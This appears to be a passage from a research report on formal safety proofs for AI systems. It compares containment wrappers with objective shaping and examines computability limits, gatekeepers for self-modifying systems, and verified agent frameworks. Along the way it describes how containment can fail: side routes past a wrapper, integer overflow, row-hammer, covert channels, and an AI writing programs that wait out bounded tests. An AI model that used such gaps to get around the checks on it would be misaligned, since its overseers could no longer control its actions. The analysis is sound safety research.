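# Formal safety proofs for AI: containing a system versus shaping its objective

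## What is a formal safety proof, and what would make one unconditional?

A formal safety proof is a mathematical derivation showing that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated safety property, given a list of assumptions. Computer scientists have written such proofs for operating-system kernels, browser kernels and encryption software. Proofs are appealing for artificial intelligence because they can cover infinitely many situations at once. Testers can try only a limited number, and a capable AI agent will sooner or later meet, or bring about, a situation that nobody tried.

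Researchers have sought such proofs through two approaches. Containment, also called boxing, limits what an AI can affect by controlling its channels to the outside, regardless of its objective. The objective-based approach tries to make an AI safe by shaping its objective or how it learns that objective. Both approaches have produced theorems, all of which depend on conditions. Starting with a proof small enough to check by hand helps show how few conditions a proof could need.

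### A payment wrapper

Suppose a company lets an AI agent spend money. The agent has no account of its own, so it sends payment requests to a small program, the wrapper. The wrapper keeps a running total of its payments and rejects any request that would take the total above 100.

T(n) is the total paid after n requests, with T(0) = 0. When the next request arrives, for some positive amount a, the wrapper computes T(n) + a. If the result is at most 100, the wrapper pays, and T(n+1) = T(n) + a. Otherwise, it pays nothing, and T(n+1) = T(n). The claim is that T(n) never exceeds 100 for any sequence of requests.

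The proof is by induction. The total starts at 0, which is at most 100. Now suppose that T(n) is at most 100 and a new request arrives. The wrapper pays only if the new total would be at most 100. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the total stays at T(n), which is at most 100 by assumption. In both cases T(n+1) is at most 100, so the claim holds for every n. For example, given requests for 60, 50 and 40, the wrapper pays the 60, rejects the 50, pays the 40 and then rejects everything after that.

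This argument holds however the agent picks its amounts, whether the agent is a chatbot, a random number generator or a highly skilled embezzler.

The model is the pair of rules for updating the total. The specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do, is that T(n) is at most 100 for every n. The assumptions are that the total starts at zero, that amounts are positive, and that the wrapper finishes one request before starting the next. The last assumption is easy to overlook. If the total is 60 and two requests for 40 arrive together, a wrapper that runs both checks before recording either payment will pay both, bringing the total to 140.

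A proof method is sound if every model it certifies as meeting a specification does meet it. A sound method may still be unable to certify a program that is in fact safe, and computability theory shows that some such failures are unavoidable. Soundness also concerns only the model. The proof applies to the real system only if everything in the trusted base works as assumed: the compiler that turned the wrapper into machine code, the processor, the proof checker if there is one, and the bank's own software, which has to pay the requested sum exactly once.

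A small difference between the model and the machine can stop a proof from applying to the real program. The proof above uses ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit. Many programs store numbers in 32 bits, where a sum that grows too large wraps round and becomes negative. With the total at 50, a request for 2,147,483,647 would produce a negative sum, which is below 100, so the wrapper would pay. The induction is still valid, but only for a wrapper whose numbers have no upper limit.

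Even when its arithmetic is right, the proof leaves out some risks. The agent may have another route to the bank, such as a card number saved in a browser or an employee willing to help. The proof assumes effect exclusivity, meaning that every outside effect of the AI passes through the verified interface. The guarantee for agent software in *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) relies on the same assumption. A compiler bug could also leave the check out of the machine code. Finally, the wrapper does not distinguish between spending $100 on a textbook and spending it on something dangerous.

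The saved card and the compiler bug each make an assumption false, and an engineer who finds them can repair them. But when the agent spends 90 on something dangerous, every assumption is true and the specification holds in the real world, because it only limits the total. To rule out such purchases, someone would have to write down precisely which purchases are acceptable, which is much harder than writing "at most 100".

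### Never and eventually

In the technical sense, a safety property means that some bad thing never happens, as in "the total never exceeds 100." A liveness property means that some good thing eventually happens, as in "every affordable request eventually goes through." Leslie Lamport drew this distinction in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider gave the formal definitions used here in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

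Safety and liveness require different proofs. To prove safety, we find a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, as we did in the induction on T(n). To prove liveness, we show that the system keeps making progress toward the required outcome and cannot do so forever without reaching it.

Safety on its own is easy to achieve. As the software newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. For example, a wrapper that rejects all requests keeps the total below 100. So anyone who reports a safety proof for an AI system should also explain what the system can still do.

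Wrappers are better suited to ensuring that something never happens than to ensuring that something eventually happens. According to the summary by Basin and colleagues (2012), Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a mechanism can enforce a policy by monitoring a program as it runs only if the policy can be described as a safety property of the program's sequence of actions. A monitor that can suppress or insert actions, rather than only halt the program, can enforce somewhat more.

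### The trusted base of a real proof

Unlike the payment wrapper, which is a toy example, seL4 is a real microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code matches its specification. They stated that the proof assumes the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware are correct.

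That list has since become shorter. On some types of processor, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output, so nobody has to trust the compiler. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the list still includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and the assumption that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. An auditor can now focus on this short list instead of many thousands of lines of code.

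But the list can never be empty. The same developers write that some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to validate those assumptions by other means. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) explains that a proof is a deduction about a formal model, whereas the security of a deployed system is an empirical matter. Its example is the row-hammer attack, in which an attacker rapidly accesses certain memory cells until a neighbouring cell changes its value, though no instruction wrote to it. The theorem still holds for the model, but real memory does not behave as the model assumes.

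In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, the seL4 team completed a proof that their kernel stops information from flowing between programs it is supposed to keep apart. They warned in print that the proof could miss a channel through a part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the processor architecture the team had verified. The kernel failed to clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so one program could in principle use it to signal to another. The hardware model had left that state out because the kernel did not use it.

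### Unconditional about what?

The assumptions behind a safety proof for an AI system concern the AI, its surroundings, or time. An assumption about the AI might be that it pursues a certain goal, or that it cannot see its own source code. The surroundings are everything else the proof relies on, including the processor, the bank, and the operator who gives the AI its tasks and reads its output. Some proposals have a verifier check actions against a world-model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to them. Their proofs then also depend on the accuracy of the world-model, which is another assumption about the surroundings. A guarantee involves an assumption about time if it is asymptotic, meaning that it holds only after some unknown point.

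The payment theorem assumes nothing about the AI except the interface through which it acts, and it holds from the first request. Its other assumptions are all about the AI's surroundings.

Assumptions about the AI can be hard to spot when they are built into the formal model. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a proof by Khakpour and others that the ARMv7 instruction set keeps one process from leaking information to another. The model includes little beyond registers and memory, so an attacker in it cannot measure time. If the attacker is an AI, the theorem applies only if someone keeps the AI from measuring time, which may be reasonable to arrange.

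It matters when a proof's guarantee takes effect. Suppose the wrapper learns to recognise fraudulent sellers, and its designer proves that after some point it will never pay one again. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, this is a liveness property rather than a safety property, because any finite run of payments to fraudsters can still be followed by good behaviour for ever. The theorem therefore puts no limit on how much money is lost before that point. Such a guarantee may be worth having when the harm can be undone, but it offers no protection against irreversible harm until the unknown point has passed.

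So a theorem can be unconditional about the AI, about the surroundings or about time, and calling it "unconditional" is incomplete without specifying which. Every theorem about a physical machine is conditional in at least one of these ways, because it assumes that its description of the machine is correct, and that is an assumption about the surroundings. The induction on T(n) needs no physical assumptions if it is read purely as a fact about numbers, but then it is no longer about a bank account.

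### Where the two approaches come from

Containment became a formal problem long before advanced AI existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. He wanted a way to confine any program, so that it could not leak the data however it behaved.

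Forbidding a program to call any other program is enough to keep it from leaking data. Lampson called this rule total isolation, and he also called it quite impractical, since programs need the operating system for almost everything. He proposed letting the confined program call a supervisor that the customer trusts, which then has to block every path by which data could escape. In Lampson's examples, a program can encode information in the bill it sends for its services. It can open and close files so that another program reads one bit at a time by checking whether they are locked. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine while an accomplice watches the system's performance. Lampson suggested listing all the channels and blocking each one, or at least limiting how much it can carry, but he conceded that there is unlikely to be a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate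 complexity. His approach assumes nothing about the confined program, but it depends on a supervisor whose trustworthiness nobody could fully establish.

Steve Omohundro's *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), published on the site Self-Aware Systems, called mathematical proof the best current technique for guaranteeing that autonomous systems are safe. Later that year, Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI, replied to this kind of claim with a post titled *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). He drew his evidence from cryptography. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that breaking his encryption scheme is as hard as factoring large numbers, but Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker who can trick the user into decrypting a chosen message can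 break it much more easily. The specification had left out that kind of attacker. A "provably secure" signature scheme from 2007 was broken two years later because its four-page proof contained a mistake.

Muehlhauser concluded that one can never be certain that the specification captures everything that matters or that the proof is free of error. The specification is now the greater concern, because software can check a proof line by line but cannot check that a specification is the one its author ought to have wanted. The seL4 developers advise anyone worried about their proofs to worry about the assumptions instead. Muehlhauser thought it would be harder to be sure of the specification for a "friendly" AI than for an encryption scheme, because it would involve a good deal of philosophy.

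Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of very capable AI, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence, answer that a proof about how an AI will behave in the real world is probably not possible even in principle, and they too point to row-hammer. Both sides can be right about what a proof is. "Provably impossible" means impossible in the model used in the proof, and a very capable AI is the kind of adversary that would look for places where that model is wrong.

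The objective-based approach takes much of its vocabulary from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he proposed that the field change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values. In an essay for Edge, he suggested starting with a machine that has very broad prior beliefs about human values and is averse to risk, so that it asks people at length what they want before it does anything serious. His later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, builds this uncertainty about the true objective into a new model for the whole field.

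A set of slides by Russell includes the option of sealing the system off from its environment, with the note "But not completely!" underneath. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) instead assumes that the robot solves a certain formal problem and asks for a theorem that the human is then better off. He has since outlined a result he would eventually like to prove, that a machine with specified components and learning algorithms will, with very high probability, behave almost as well for humans as any machine of the same computational and physical power could. He wants this to hold however intelligent the components become, and he grants that nobody is close to proving it for a really intelligent machine in the real world.

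Such a theorem would cover exactly the cases that the payment wrapper leaves open. An agent that wants what its operator wants will not use the saved card number, and it will care what the money buys. But unlike the wrapper, the theorem requires assuming that the AI solves the right problem.

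## Does computability theory rule out proofs of safety?

Safety proofs about containers and about objectives both have to establish what some program will do. Computability theory studies which questions a computer could answer with unlimited time and memory. Proofs dating back to the 1930s show that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, and several authors have concluded from them that nobody can prove a sufficiently capable AI safe. The mathematics is well established, but there is disagreement about whether it supports this conclusion.

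### Halting and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose one could, and call it D. Given a program's code and an input, D always outputs "halts" or "runs forever". We can then write another program, G, which takes a piece of code and uses D to check whether that code halts when given itself as input. If D outputs "halts", G loops forever, and if D outputs "runs forever", G stops. When G runs on its own code, D's output is about G itself, and G does the opposite. D is therefore wrong about G, so no program can be correct in every case.

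If a program halts, we can find that out by running it and waiting, but no method can recognise every program that runs forever. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, since a question is decidable only if some program always answers it correctly in finite time.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same is true of almost every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then it is undecidable. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that we can decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states by counting them.

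### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They model the AI as a program R that takes the state of the world as input D and then acts on the world. To contain it, we need a function Harm(R, D) that returns true if running R on D would harm humans, and a function Control(R, D) that blocks the run if Harm returns true and allows it otherwise. They prove as follows that Harm cannot exist.

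1. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions. It runs T on I in isolation, where T can affect nobody, and then it runs a procedure that harms humans.
2. HaltHarm reaches its second instruction only if T halts. So it is harmful exactly when T halts on I, and safe exactly when T never halts.
3. Suppose that Harm exists and always gives the right answer. Applied to HaltHarm, it tells us whether T halts on I.
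4. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

If Harm does not exist, neither does Control. But "containment" here is much stronger than boxing, because Control must allow every harmless run as well as block every harmful one. A sealed box does not meet this requirement, and neither does the payment wrapper, which blocks some harmless purchases. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss sealing an AI in a Faraday cage but reject it because it would lose the AI's benefits, not because it would be unsafe.

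The proof so far covers arbitrary programs, so extending it to superintelligence requires another premise. The paper assumes that R, the superintelligent program, must be able to simulate any program on any input, because R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex. It also assumes that R's language includes an operation that harms humans, and concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. The abstract of the 2021 journal version, by Alfonseca and colleagues, limits the claim to "total containment".

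The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied in February 2021. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* accepts the theorem but objects that engineers are not interested in arbitrary programs. They choose particular programs, and they can choose ones they are able to reason about. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER responds to the added premise by arguing that an AI could surpass humans at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary subroutines, and that its designers could build it not to run them.

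Computability theory does not rule out safety proofs for particular programs, and the formally verified seL4 microkernel is a good illustration. The halting theorem shows that every checker fails on some program, but it gives us no reason to think that the program we want to verify is one of those.

The answer to the added premise is weaker now than it was in 2021. AI agents routinely write programs in general-purpose languages and submit them to be run, and nobody chose those programs in advance. An agent that could not do this would be much less useful.

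Being able to run any program makes an AI's safety undecidable only if the results of those programs can also trigger the harmful operation. Consider an interpreter that can run any program but has no instruction for sending messages. We can easily prove that it will never send a message, even though whether a program inside it will ever halt is undecidable. Similarly, the agent behind the payment wrapper can run any program, and the total still never exceeds 100. HaltHarm works only because nothing prevents the harmful procedure from running once T halts.

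Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that a solution to the harming problem would have to simulate R. The induction on T(n) simulated nothing.

### What a finite record can settle

Suppose, then, that an AI does write arbitrary programs, and that we want to decide from the code whether each may run. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks how much such a gatekeeper can do. (This paper is a preprint, as are all the other papers from 2025 and 2026 in this part of the report's subject, and preprints need not pass peer review.)

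The gatekeeper applies three rules to a program. The program must never perform a forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle pictures as opening a safe, it must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it received, and it must eventually answer every request. The gatekeeper may rely on a verdict only if it comes with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, a certificate that a program opens the safe could be the number of steps it takes to do so, which the checker would verify by running the program for that many steps.

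A group of programs is confirmable if some procedure eventually says yes to every program in the group and never says yes to one outside it. The procedure may run forever on the outsiders. Pérez-Acle proves that the three rules differ in what we can confirm:

| Rule | Can we confirm every violation? | Can we confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report for both memos | No | No |
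| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

In the safe example, we can catch violations by watching the program run, but HaltHarm shows why we cannot identify every program that never commits one. In the memo example, two reports that agree so far may differ later. If one run has published a line and the other has not, the program may be leaking the secret, or one run may just be slower. In the request example, an unanswered request may still get its answer, and a program that has answered a thousand requests may ignore the next.

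One theorem explains all three rows. A group of programs is confirmable exactly when we can mechanically list a collection of finite records such that a program belongs to the group if and only if its visible behaviour contains one of them. A finite record can show that a program has opened the safe, which nothing the program does later can undo, but it can't show that the program never will. This matches Alpern and Schneider's definition, in which every violation of a safety property happens at some identifiable point.

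It is also useful to anyone writing rules. Evidence can confirm that a program meets the requirement "publishes a signed statement before acting", because the program meets it by doing something visible.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, illustrates the difficulty. Consider a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds a counterexample. The program is a few lines long and easy to read, and it is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but they have no proof. Pérez-Acle ran the program with limits between 10 and a million steps, and it passed every test. The same tests caught, at step 1,001, a similar program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million.

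A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would also prove this program safe. The example therefore shows that a safety proof can be as hard as a famous open problem, but not that the program's safety is unprovable. A gatekeeper can also refuse the program, probably with little loss.

For any sound checker, though, we can construct a safe program that it will never certify. Let q be a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the checker accepted such a certificate, q would open the safe, and the checker would have certified an unsafe program. A sound checker therefore never certifies q, so the search never ends and q is safe. The program q is longer than the checker by only a fixed amount. This argument proves q safe by assuming that the checker is sound, so q's safety can be proved, though not by that checker.

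### Finite machines and time limits

Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question decidable for any machine that receives no further input and does nothing at random. Such a machine with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states, and each state determines the next. After 2^n steps it must have repeated a state, and from then on it cycles through the same states. So we can run it for 2^n steps, and if it has not opened the safe by then, it never will.

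This method is usable for a very small machine. A 32-bit total has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a laptop can go through them all. A machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With one kilobyte, the number of states has 2,467 digits.

A cleverer method cannot avoid running the program in every case, as Pérez-Acle shows with a variant of Turing's argument. Take any checker meant to decide whether a program opens the safe within T steps. Write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well within the limit, the program has time to make the prediction false. A checker that is always right must therefore spend roughly T steps on this program, about as long as running it in a sandbox would take. For a machine with n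 bits of memory, setting T to 2^n shows that the checker needs on the order of 2^n steps on some program.

In a small experiment, Pérez-Acle paired each of eight gatekeepers with a program written to defeat it, under limits of 8 to 1,024 steps. One gatekeeper simulated the program for the full limit and was right every time. The other seven, which took shortcuts such as simulating half the steps or searching the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time.

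These computational demands apply to methods that must be right about every program. A proof about one program can skip the enumeration, as the induction on T(n) did. Proofs about large finite systems can still require a lot of computation, and the amount needed to verify neural networks is a serious obstacle in its own right.

Gumbau Mezquita offers a different argument against relying on finiteness. He concedes that safety is decidable for one fixed finite system, but points out that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in all finite systems, a result Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The result is sound, but a company that deploys an AI needs a proof about its own hardware, not about every possible finite machine. Gumbau Mezquita asks for more because an AI may modify itself into a configuration that nobody has checked.

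### What a gatekeeper can still promise

A gatekeeper does not need to judge every program correctly. Let P be the set of programs it may admit and O the smaller set that it is obliged to admit. It needs a set A that contains everything in O and nothing outside P:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet its obligations exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some programs, A only needs to be confirmable. For example, suppose the gatekeeper only has to admit two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. These programs are easy to recognise and all obey the three rules, so the set of these programs can serve as A.

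Some working systems already accept only programs that are proved safe. The checker for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel, admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. With proof-carrying code, the program's author must supply a proof, and the recipient only checks it. A run-time monitor instead stops a forbidden operation when the program attempts it, so it doesn't need to classify the program beforehand.

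These methods are less useful because they also reject safe models, sometimes many of them. Pérez-Acle tested every possible model of a certain kind with three, four and five states, using the crudest rule, which admits a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The rule never admitted an unsafe model, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A more careful rule would admit more of the safe models.

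To see how often ordinary programs cause trouble, he generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of them were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4 and 30.2% of those of length 24. With 32 steps, the figure for the longest programs fell to 0.2%, and with 128 steps the test missed none. Tests of the memo rule, however, wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs no matter how long they ran. In the cases he examined, the program published the same endless report in both runs but at different speeds, so the two versions never matched when compared.

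Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones, but he does not claim that his random programs resemble those of deployed agents. This reservation matters because a random program has no tendency to wait until the test is over, whereas an AI trying to pass a test it knew about could write a program that waits for 129 steps. Long tests therefore give much less assurance against a capable opponent than against accidents. A gatekeeper that admits only programs it can prove safe is equally reliable against both.

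### Two broader impossibility claims

Two further preprints draw more general conclusions. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) measures the complexity of an AI's behaviour by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. The paper proves that for any sound formal theory, there is a threshold for n above which the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "this behaviour complies with the policy and its complexity exceeds n". If such proofs existed for arbitrarily large n, a short program could search for one and print the description of the behaviour, contradicting the claim that the behaviour is complex.

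Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour of high complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier has to prove only that the behaviour complies, not that it is complex. For example, if the policy is that every output must begin with a zero, a verifier can certify any compliant output by reading its first digit, however complex the rest is.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. The result depends heavily on how the paper defines these terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is generally intelligent if it can solve every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

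In its simplest form, the proof uses a program that queries the system on whether the program itself always terminates. If the system answers yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. A safe system cannot answer yes, so the program stops. A human who trusts the system can therefore prove that the program terminates, but the system can never give that answer.

This is q again, with the human allowed to assume that the checker is sound. The result concerns truthful answers and does not directly address harm. A system that replied "don't know" to this one contrived question would fail the definition of general intelligence, but it is hard to see what else it would lose. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions could be compatible and still useful in practice.

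### Systems that modify themselves

A proof about a particular program is less useful if the program will soon change. An AI that rewrites its own code needs a procedure for deciding which changes to accept, and that procedure has to work on changes nobody has seen yet.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026), a preprint whose main theorems come with computer-checkable proofs, shows that no automatic gate can always finish, accept every improvement and reject everything else. In the proof, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. Its proposed replacement runs the gate on the replacement's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts, the replacement scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects, the replacement scores 1, so the gate has turned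 down an improvement. Adding randomness to the gate does not help. Hiding the gate's code makes such a replacement harder to find, but one still exists.

A time limit restores the guarantee, but only for the score measured within that limit. Moser and colleagues show that this guarantee may be worth little over many rounds. For example, a program might solve all ten of its tasks correctly but too slowly for the limit, giving it a measured score of 0 and a true score of 10. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task, but it stops solving another of the slow ones. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. Each update raised the measured score, so the gate was correct by that measure to accept it. This failure requires neither an adversary nor a self-referential program.

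A gate works better if it doesn't have to accept every improvement. It can require a proof that a change is an improvement and reject any proposal without one. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after finding such a proof. If the proof system is sound, such a gate never accepts a bad change, but it will reject infinitely many good ones.

Proof-based self-modification also faces the Löbian obstacle, which Moser and colleagues mention, citing 2013 work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Suppose an agent reasons in some formal theory and wants to build a successor that will act only on what it can prove in the same theory. To approve the successor without checking each of its future proofs, the agent would like to prove that whatever the theory proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out, because a consistent theory that includes arithmetic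 can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but then each generation has to reason in a weaker theory than the last.

The obstacle arises only when safety depends on trusting the successor's reasoning. The agent behind the payment wrapper can replace itself with any successor, any number of times, and the total stays at or below 100.

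The same example is also evidence against Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion about self-modification. He proves that, for certain self-rewriting rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve a given safety property. He then concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification. But the theorem assumes a rule that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. If designers choose a rule that provably preserves safety, the theorem does not apply, and the system can keep changing. Even under a rule that can make a safe program unsafe, the theorem does not rule out a proof about a particular sequence of rewrites.

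A gate might also settle for being wrong occasionally. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, also a preprint, sets two conditions for such a gate. Let δ(n) be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposed change if that change is unsafe, and let t(n) be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The conditions are that

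δ(1) + δ(2) + δ(3) + … is finite, and t(1) + t(2) + t(3) + … is infinite.

The condition on δ leaves some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. Suppose that every proposal from the second onwards is unsafe, that the gate's errors are independent, and that δ(n) = 1/n². The probability that the gate accepts none of these proposals is then (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which equals one half. If δ(n) stayed at 1% forever, the probability would be zero. The condition on t rules out a gate that achieves safety by gradually ceasing to accept anything.

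Scrivens shows that many gates cannot meet both conditions. If a gate judges changes by measured features, and safe and unsafe changes overlap on those features, then t(n) is at most a constant times a fractional power of δ(n). The sum of the t(n) is then finite if δ(n) shrinks as fast as 1/n^p for some p greater than 1 and the overlap meets a technical condition. This result does not apply to some slower schedules, or when the features separate safe changes from unsafe ones. In one worked example with a million steps and δ(n) that sum to 1, the t(n) can sum to at most about 87. Scrivens puts the figure at about 500,000 for a gate that relies on proof.

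His proof-based gate starts from a system that somebody has already verified, such as a controller whose path always stays at least a distance m from any obstacle. If changing the controller's parameters by a distance d shifts the path by at most L × d, then every version closer than m/L to the original is safe. The gate accepts exactly those versions, so δ(n) is always zero.

This satisfies both conditions, but the second counts accepted changes without measuring how much they improve anything. Every accepted version lies within m/L of the original, and to go further someone has to verify a new starting point. The gate is itself a yes-or-no rule, so its advantage is not really that it proves rather than classifies, although Scrivens presents it that way. It escapes the limit because the feature it uses is distance from a verified system, and no unsafe changes lie at small distances.

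### Which proofs remain possible

These theorems rule out a procedure that accepts any program, always finishes, and is always right about whether the program will ever do some specified bad thing. They also rule out an automatic test that accepts all improvements and nothing else. If we limit how long the program runs, an exact checker is possible, but in the worst case it takes about as long as running the program.

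Undecidability results do not rule out a safety proof for a particular program, a checker that rejects anything it cannot prove safe, or a mechanism that guards the dangerous operation, though such a mechanism can enforce only some policies. The results also do not require any of these proofs to assume anything about the AI's goals or intelligence.

CSER's point that engineers can choose programs they are able to reason about applies well to a wrapper, which a person can write in a few lines with the proof already in mind. It applies much less well to a learned system, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data in training rather than chosen one by one by an engineer.

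## What can be proved about a container if nothing is assumed about the AI inside?

The payment wrapper controls one kind of action, but AI agents also read files, search databases and send messages. They do this through an agentic framework, the software that turns an AI's output into actions, carries them out and returns the results. Programmers write this software line by line, so they can verify it even if they understand very little about the AI that uses it. Moon and Varshney call this approach containment verification. In their paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which fall under gravity when the operators lose active control.

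### An AI that could do anything

Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represent the AI as a procedure that returns an action but has no body, which is known as a havoc model. Since nothing specifies which action the procedure returns, Dafny accepts a proof only if it works for every possible action.

"Every possible action" here means every value of a type the programmer has defined, with entries such as "read the file at this path" or "call this tool". A parser converts the AI's text into a value of that type.

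The container responds to each action with a boundary event, which is what then happens outside the container, such as a payment. A refusal counts as an event with no effect. The policy, written Π(s, a, e, s′), is a condition on the container's state s before the step, the action a, the event e, and the state s′ afterwards. Because the policy covers events as well as states, a container that made forbidden payments would violate it even if its log showed no violations.

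### Refinement and the soundness theorem

A container's code may be too complicated for anyone to see directly that it is safe, so Moon and Varshney use two models. The abstract model is simple enough to prove safe, and the concrete model follows how the code works. They then prove that the concrete model refines the abstract one, meaning that everything the concrete model does corresponds to something the abstract model could have done.

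For example, let the abstract model be the payment wrapper, which keeps a total T and pays a request for a only if T + a is at most 100. Suppose the programmer wrote the code differently. It stores the remaining allowance B, which starts at 100. It pays if a is at most B, and then subtracts a from B. We call a state of the abstract model and a state of the concrete model related if T + B = 100. Refinement has three conditions:

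- R1, the start: the two initial states are related. Here T = 0 and B = 100, which add up to 100.
- R2, each step: if the current states are related and the concrete model responds to an action, the abstract model can respond to the same action with a matching event, and the new states are related too. Here, a ≤ B is the same condition as T + a ≤ 100, so both models pay or both refuse. After a payment the states are T + a and B − a, which still add up to 100.
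- R3, safety: if the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy. Here, if the new total is at most 100, the new allowance is at least 0.

A wrapper with the 32-bit fault described earlier fails R2, because it pays a request that the abstract wrapper can only refuse. Dafny would reject the proof if the concrete model includes 32-bit arithmetic.

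The soundness theorem has two premises. The abstract model must obey its policy for every sequence of actions, and the concrete model must refine the abstract one. The conclusion is that the concrete model obeys its own policy at every step, whatever AI supplies the actions. The proof is by induction:

1. Take any AI, and any run of the concrete model that this AI could produce.
2. By R1, the two models start in related states.
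3. Suppose the states are related before some step. By R2, the abstract model has a step with the same action and a matching event, and it ends in a related state. Repeating this for each step gives a complete run of the abstract model, with exactly the actions that the AI chose.
4. The abstract model obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, so it obeys it in this run.
5. By R3, each step of the concrete run obeys the concrete policy.

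The AI's intelligence is irrelevant because the AI can influence the run only through the actions it chooses, and the first premise covers every choice. Proving that premise usually requires its own induction, like the one on T(n). The method is standard in software verification, and Moon and Varshney's contribution is to apply it to the software around an AI.

### PocketFlow

They tested the approach on PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. PocketFlow represents an agent's work as a graph. Each node does one job and emits an action, and the framework follows the edge with that label to the next node. Moon and Varshney verified the loop that does this, for an interface with four types of action. They proved three invariants:

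- Every file path that the agent reads lies inside a chosen workspace folder.
- Every tool that the agent calls is on an approved list.
- The number of steps never exceeds a fixed limit.

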